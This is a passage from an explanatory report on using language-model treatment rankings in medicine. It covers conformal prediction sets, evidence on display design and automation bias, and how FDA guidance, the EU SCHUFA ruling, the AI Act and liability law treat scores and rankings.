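A list of fixed length is often too long for an easy case and too short for a hard one. A prediction set varies in length and has a guarantee about how often it contains the right answer. In an example from *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), the software reports at 95% confidence that a patient has disease B or D. A higher confidence level makes the set larger.

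The method behind the guarantee is called conformal prediction. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) describes the common version, which sets aside past cases to calibrate an existing model. Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases in which a tumour board chose one of the three prostate treatments. For each case, a model gives the probability that the board would choose each treatment. The software then does three things:

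1. It gives each past case a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the treatment the board chose.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with *n* past cases and an allowed error rate α, it takes the score at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, it keeps every treatment whose strangeness score would be no higher than the threshold.

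If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every treatment with a probability of at least 0.15. These probabilities are invented:

| | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Surveillance | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.80 | Surveillance |
| Second patient | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Radiotherapy, surveillance |
| Third patient | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | All three |

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new patient is like the past ones, his score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among theirs. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the board's choice at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor model produces larger sets.

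#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over patients. If one patient in ten is frail, the sets could contain the right treatment for only 55% of frail patients and 94% of the others, and the average would still be about 90%. Calibrating separately for frail patients would fix this if the hospital has enough of them.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past cases the hospital might have used. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians could read it as permission to calibrate on too few cases, because it formally holds for any number. With nine past cases, the real rate has about a 13% chance of being below 80%, compared with under 1% with 99 cases. Past and future patients must also be statistically alike, so a new guideline or a different model requires recalibration.

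A harder problem is what counts as the right answer. A diagnosis doesn't depend on what the doctor does next, but *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) points out that the result of a treatment depends on which treatment the doctor chooses. It adapts the method to cover the possible outcomes of different actions. The example above avoids the problem by predicting the board's choice, so it guarantees that the set contains what the board would have chosen, which may not be what is best for the patient or what he wants.

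Prediction sets can also meet their coverage guarantee and still be of little use. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared sets with the labels that several experts had given to each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) found 14 papers on clinical applications, and most of the research was done without input from practising clinicians. A randomised experiment outside medicine found that people were more accurate with sets of varying size than with fixed-size lists that offered the same guarantee. That is encouraging, but doctors who stay with the first item on a list of five might do the same with a set of two.

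### Which design features have evidence behind them

| Feature | Evidence from clinicians | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Warning light on doubtful advice | Higher scores in one trial | Supported, but only against planted errors |
| Reasons the doctor can check | Gains for radiologists and dermatologists | Supported for diagnosis |
| Doctor's own view first | Less deference, but worse final decisions in one trial when the AI was strong | Useful when the judge is unproven |
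| Hiding unreliable output | Fewer false alarms, more missed treatments | Works, with a cost the hospital must watch |
| Evidence without a recommendation | No clear gain in one small experiment | Plausible |
| Unranked list | No clear effect late, better accuracy early | Plausible as a reminder of missing options |
| Hiding the total scores | None in these experiments | Plausible |
| Prediction sets | None in these experiments | Plausible |

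The two features supported by evidence both help the doctor find out whether a particular piece of advice is wrong. Doctors in the Pakistani trial still made errors after being trained in the limits of language models. The training may have reduced errors, but every participant received it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The case for a ranked list without reasons is the weakest, though such a list is the easiest output for a hospital to build.

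A hospital can test its own display before using it on patients. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a suitable set-up, in which intensive-care physicians examined six simulated patients with sepsis, prescribed treatment, and received both safe and unsafe AI recommendations. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of these labels. For prostate treatment, the hospital could plant some rankings that put a clearly unsuitable option first, such as surgery for a man too frail for an anaesthetic. It should count how often doctors follow the planted rankings and how often they reject sound ones, because a display that made doctors suspicious of every ranking would score well if the hospital measured only the first.

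## When the law treats a score or ranking as a decision

How closely doctors follow a ranking also affects how the law treats it. In the United States, software that ranks treatments for a doctor can avoid regulation as a medical device, while software that names a single treatment often can't. This gives designers a legal reason to have software rank treatments instead of choosing one. That reason is weaker in the European Union, whose highest court has ruled that producing a score can itself be a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily.

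### The American exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted clinical decision support that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets those criteria.

| To be exempt, the software must | What this means for the prostate judge |
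|---|---|
| 1. Not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | It can read the radiologist's report but not the MRI scan |
| 2. Display, analyse or print medical information | It can use the patient's record and the ProtecT results |
| 3. Support or give recommendations to a health professional | It can give the doctor a ranked list |
| 4. Let the professional review the basis independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation | It must show her what the ranking rests on |

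Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, and its developer may need FDA's permission to sell it. Software that meets all four is exempt from FDA review before sale, so the exemption doesn't show that its rankings are good. A regulated tool that names one treatment could have had far more testing than an exempt tool that ranks three.

### A ranked list or a single answer

The FDA says that a prioritised list of treatment options meets the third criterion, and gives examples for arthritis, glaucoma and an irregular heartbeat. Software that gives a specific treatment output or directive fails it. So "surveillance 7.4, radiotherapy 6.2, surgery 5.0" would meet the criterion but "choose surveillance" would not, even if the same model produced both from the same calculation.

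*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares FDA's new guidance with the stricter 2022 version, which treated software as a device if it gave a single output or a risk score for a disease. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and some software that predicts a patient's risk of heart disease.

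The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially "non-device". But Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides from an FDA webinar, that such software still fails the third of the four criteria for non-device status and that FDA is choosing not to enforce the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA can reverse that choice. A developer who relies on it has less protection than one whose software ranks several options and meets all four criteria.

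The new policy wouldn't cover the prostate doctor's judge if it named one treatment, because three are defensible. It also wouldn't cover software that tells a doctor to give antibiotics for bacterial meningitis. That may be the only appropriate treatment, but the decision is urgent, which causes a problem under the fourth criterion. The policy mainly helps with decisions that have one good answer and leave time to check it.

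FDA doesn't say how close in quality the options on a list must be. A designer could turn a single answer into a ranking by adding two poor treatments below it. FDA could object that the software still directs the doctor's judgment, which the third criterion rules out, but the guidance has no example of such a list.

### Where the exemption stops

#### Urgent decisions

FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse when a doctor must act quickly, because she has no time to consider other information. It therefore treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. It does the same for software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, but does not regulate software that makes longer-range predictions from the same data.

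Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that FDA supports its concern with one article from 2004. The newer experiments on clinicians are better evidence of automation bias, but they also suggest that extra time won't remove it, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial were not making urgent decisions.

#### Images and patterns

Software that analyses an MRI scan is a device, even if it only produces a ranked list of possible diagnoses, but software that uses the radiologist's written report can be exempt. Similarly, a program that analyses a file of a patient's genetic variants to recommend drugs is a device, but a doctor can type the result of an authorised mutation test into exempt software and get a list of approved lung-cancer drugs.

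Repeated blood tests are harder to classify, and the prostate patient's surveillance depends on them. FDA treats one laboratory result as medical information but repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern. In its examples, software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's series of blood tests is a device, while software that suggests intravenous fluids from daily blood tests can be exempt. A prostate blood test every few months seems closer to the second example, but neither example covers such a slow trend, so a developer whose judge scores that trend should still ask FDA.

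#### Tools for patients

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, though under separate policies FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk tools.

This makes it harder to let a patient set his own weights. If the doctor enters them and goes through the ranking with him, the software still seems to be for her use. If he logs in at home, changes the weights and sees the ranking change, it is probably a medical device. A hospital that wants the ranking to reflect the patient's values therefore has a regulatory reason to have the doctor enter the weights, whether or not that is the best way to find out what the patient wants.

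### Reviewing the basis of a score

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, which information it needs, how the method works and how they tested it. The output should also show the doctor any missing or unexpected patient data.

Two of FDA's examples show how much these details matter. In both, a program ranks approved treatments using outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies.

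| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor has the time and training to assess the studies | Yes | Yes |
| Software identifies the patient data it used | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor can see the full study reports | Yes | No |
| Software identifies the studies closest to this patient | Yes | No |
| Software shows warnings and contraindications | Yes | No |
| FDA's classification | Not a device | Device |

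The prostate judge could match the first column if the hospital attached the ProtecT papers, stated that the trial monitored men differently from current surveillance, and listed each treatment's contraindications.

That shows the doctor the evidence but not how the model turned it into a score. FDA says it helps if she can see how the software applied its logic to her patient. One of its examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the criterion partly because the doctor can't tell which variables had the most influence. A program that follows a guideline can list the rules it used, but a language model's written reason for scoring surgery 3 out of 10 may leave out what affected the score, such as the treatment's place in the prompt. FDA also asks for a description of the data behind the method, and a hospital that uses a general-purpose model usually can't say what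 data the model was trained on.

"Reviewing the basis" could mean checking whether the evidence supports the score, however the model arrived at it, and a language model judge can meet that standard. It could also mean checking what produced the score, a stricter standard that no current judge fully meets. The guidance has no example involving a language model. Parts of it favour the easier standard, since FDA asks only for a summary of the general approach, and Gonzalez and Newberger think it now expects less detail than in 2022. The mammogram example favours the stricter standard, so a developer can't be sure which one FDA would apply.

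A well-designed rubric reduces the problem under either standard. If the weights are written down and the scale is defined, the doctor can recompute the totals by hand and check any score that comes straight from a published rate. The only part she can't reconstruct is the model's adjustment for this man, and the software can show his scores with and without it. If the model instead produces the whole ranking in one step, she can check almost none of it.

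The criterion is also weak because it concerns what the software is intended to make possible, which may differ from what doctors do. Radiologists mostly followed the first item on one list, even when it was wrong. A list like that could meet the third criterion and still work as a single answer. FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests to show that they meet the fourth criterion. Planting some bad rankings, as suggested earlier, would work well in these tests.

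### A credit score that was a decision

European law comes closer to regulating scores by how people use them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates scores to predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and a broad outline of the method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, calling them trade secrets.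 It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. The woman appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

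1. There must be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
2. It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the case met this condition.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant.

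The Court of Justice concluded that producing the score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person's safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. She can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind it.

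### Applying the ruling to a treatment ranking

The judgment is about credit, so applying it to medicine is an inference. If a developer's software ranks treatments and doctors nearly always choose the first, then by the same reasoning, producing the ranking could be a decision under Article 22. The doctor's signature would not prevent this, just as the bank's refusal letter didn't in the SCHUFA case.

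The prostate case differs in several ways. The doctor writes the list of treatments, and she and the patient may set the weights, so the ranking isn't based solely on automated processing the way a credit score is. Unlike a loan applicant, who can't overrule the bank, the patient can turn down the top-ranked treatment. And if the hospital runs the model itself, it can't send the patient elsewhere for an explanation. The ruling therefore fits some other medical uses better, such as a score that determines who gets an intensive-care bed.

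If Article 22 did apply, the rules would be stricter than for an ordinary decision, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection. Software could make the decision only with suitable safeguards, and only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. That consent would have to cover the use of software to choose the treatment, so consent to surgery alone would not be enough.

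The hospital would also owe him meaningful information about the ranking's logic. SCHUFA refused to disclose its weights, but a hospital whose judge ranks treatments in one step has no written weights to disclose. It can show him the prompt and the reason the model wrote, but it may be unable to say how much weight leakage had in the ranking compared with the risk of spread.

#### How much reliance is too much

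The Court of Justice set no threshold for how heavily a recipient must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision. Nathan Genicot observes in Verfassungsblog that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it but not when another does. This creates a problem for whoever produces the score, because some duties to inform people apply before the processing starts, when nobody knows how much the recipient will rely on the result.

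A hospital is in a better position than SCHUFA, because it can measure reliance among its own doctors. Counting how often they choose the judge's first option can be misleading, because they might have chosen it without seeing the ranking. Suppose doctors record their own choice for 200 patients before they see the ranking, and 150 of those choices match the judge's first option. Afterwards, 190 match, so final agreement is 95%. It is more informative to look at the 50 cases where the doctors had disagreed with the judge. They switched to its choice in 40 of them, or 80%.

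Even that 80% figure doesn't prove that the doctors deferred to the judge. If the judge was usually right in those 50 cases and the doctors switched after checking its reasons, they were using it well. But a hospital with that figure and no record of why its doctors switched would struggle to show that they were still making the decisions.

### The European rules now

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would change Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that they could make automated decisions the default in areas such as credit and employment and reduce human intervention to a formality. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position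 in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text can't start until the European Parliament has settled its own. Until the institutions agree, the version of Article 22 that the court interpreted in the SCHUFA case remains in force.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies whether or not a ranking counts as a decision. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions particularly for systems that make recommendations for people to act on.

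The duty has not started to apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the first formal amendments to the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
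| AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

Medical devices are among the products with the later deadline, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, a summary of the political agreement in May. A language model that ranks treatments would probably have the same deadline, because EU device law generally covers software that informs treatment decisions.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. The requirements themselves are mostly unchanged. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the oversight duties for stand-alone systems remain the same, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the amendments as largely cosmetic and mainly a way to gain time. A hospital that buys a judge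 now may still be using it in 2028, so it should ask the developer how the display helps doctors notice and overrule a bad ranking.

### Decisions about insurance coverage

Some American states have also regulated how insurers decide whether to pay for care. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, lets insurers use software to review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. The software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups.

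The law allows an insurer to consider a score when refusing a request, but not to let the score decide the refusal. An insurer can still approve requests automatically, because the law restricts automation only when the result could leave a patient without care. This is sensible because a wrong approval costs the insurer money but doesn't deprive the patient of treatment, as a wrong refusal can.

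But a physician could sign off on denials without thinking about them, just as a doctor could with rankings. A 2025 Arizona law addresses this more directly by requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Under that law, as under the SCHUFA ruling, it matters how much the person relied on the recommendation as well as who signed.

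### Liability for following or rejecting a ranking

These rules don't determine who is liable if the patient is harmed. In US malpractice cases, the test is generally whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have given in the same circumstances. Under that test, a doctor who follows a ranking can still be negligent, and rejecting one isn't negligent in itself. There is little case law on AI rankings, so it's unclear how much weight a jury would give one.

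Suppose the model ranks surveillance first, but the man has surgery and is left incontinent. His lawyer could present the stored ranking as evidence that surgery was a poor choice. The doctor's best defence would be a note written at the time, showing that the man understood the risk of leakage and cared more about removing the cancer. If she had instead followed a ranking that put surgery first, and missed a heart condition that any competent doctor would have asked about, the ranking would probably not protect her. The American exemption assumes that she relies mainly on her own judgment, which makes it harder for her to blame the software.

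The patient may also have a claim against the developer. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. He would still have to show that the ranking was defective and that the defect caused his injury. Causation could be difficult to show when a doctor chose the treatment.

Doctors may overestimate the legal risk of overruling software. In the trauma experiment described earlier, several clinicians worried that overruling the system could cause legal trouble. If that fear leads a hospital's doctors to accept the first option nearly every time, the system's rankings become more like the credit score in the SCHUFA case. The hospital can make this less likely by asking doctors for a one-line reason for every choice. If it asks only doctors who depart from the ranking, accepting the first option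 will be less work and will seem safer.
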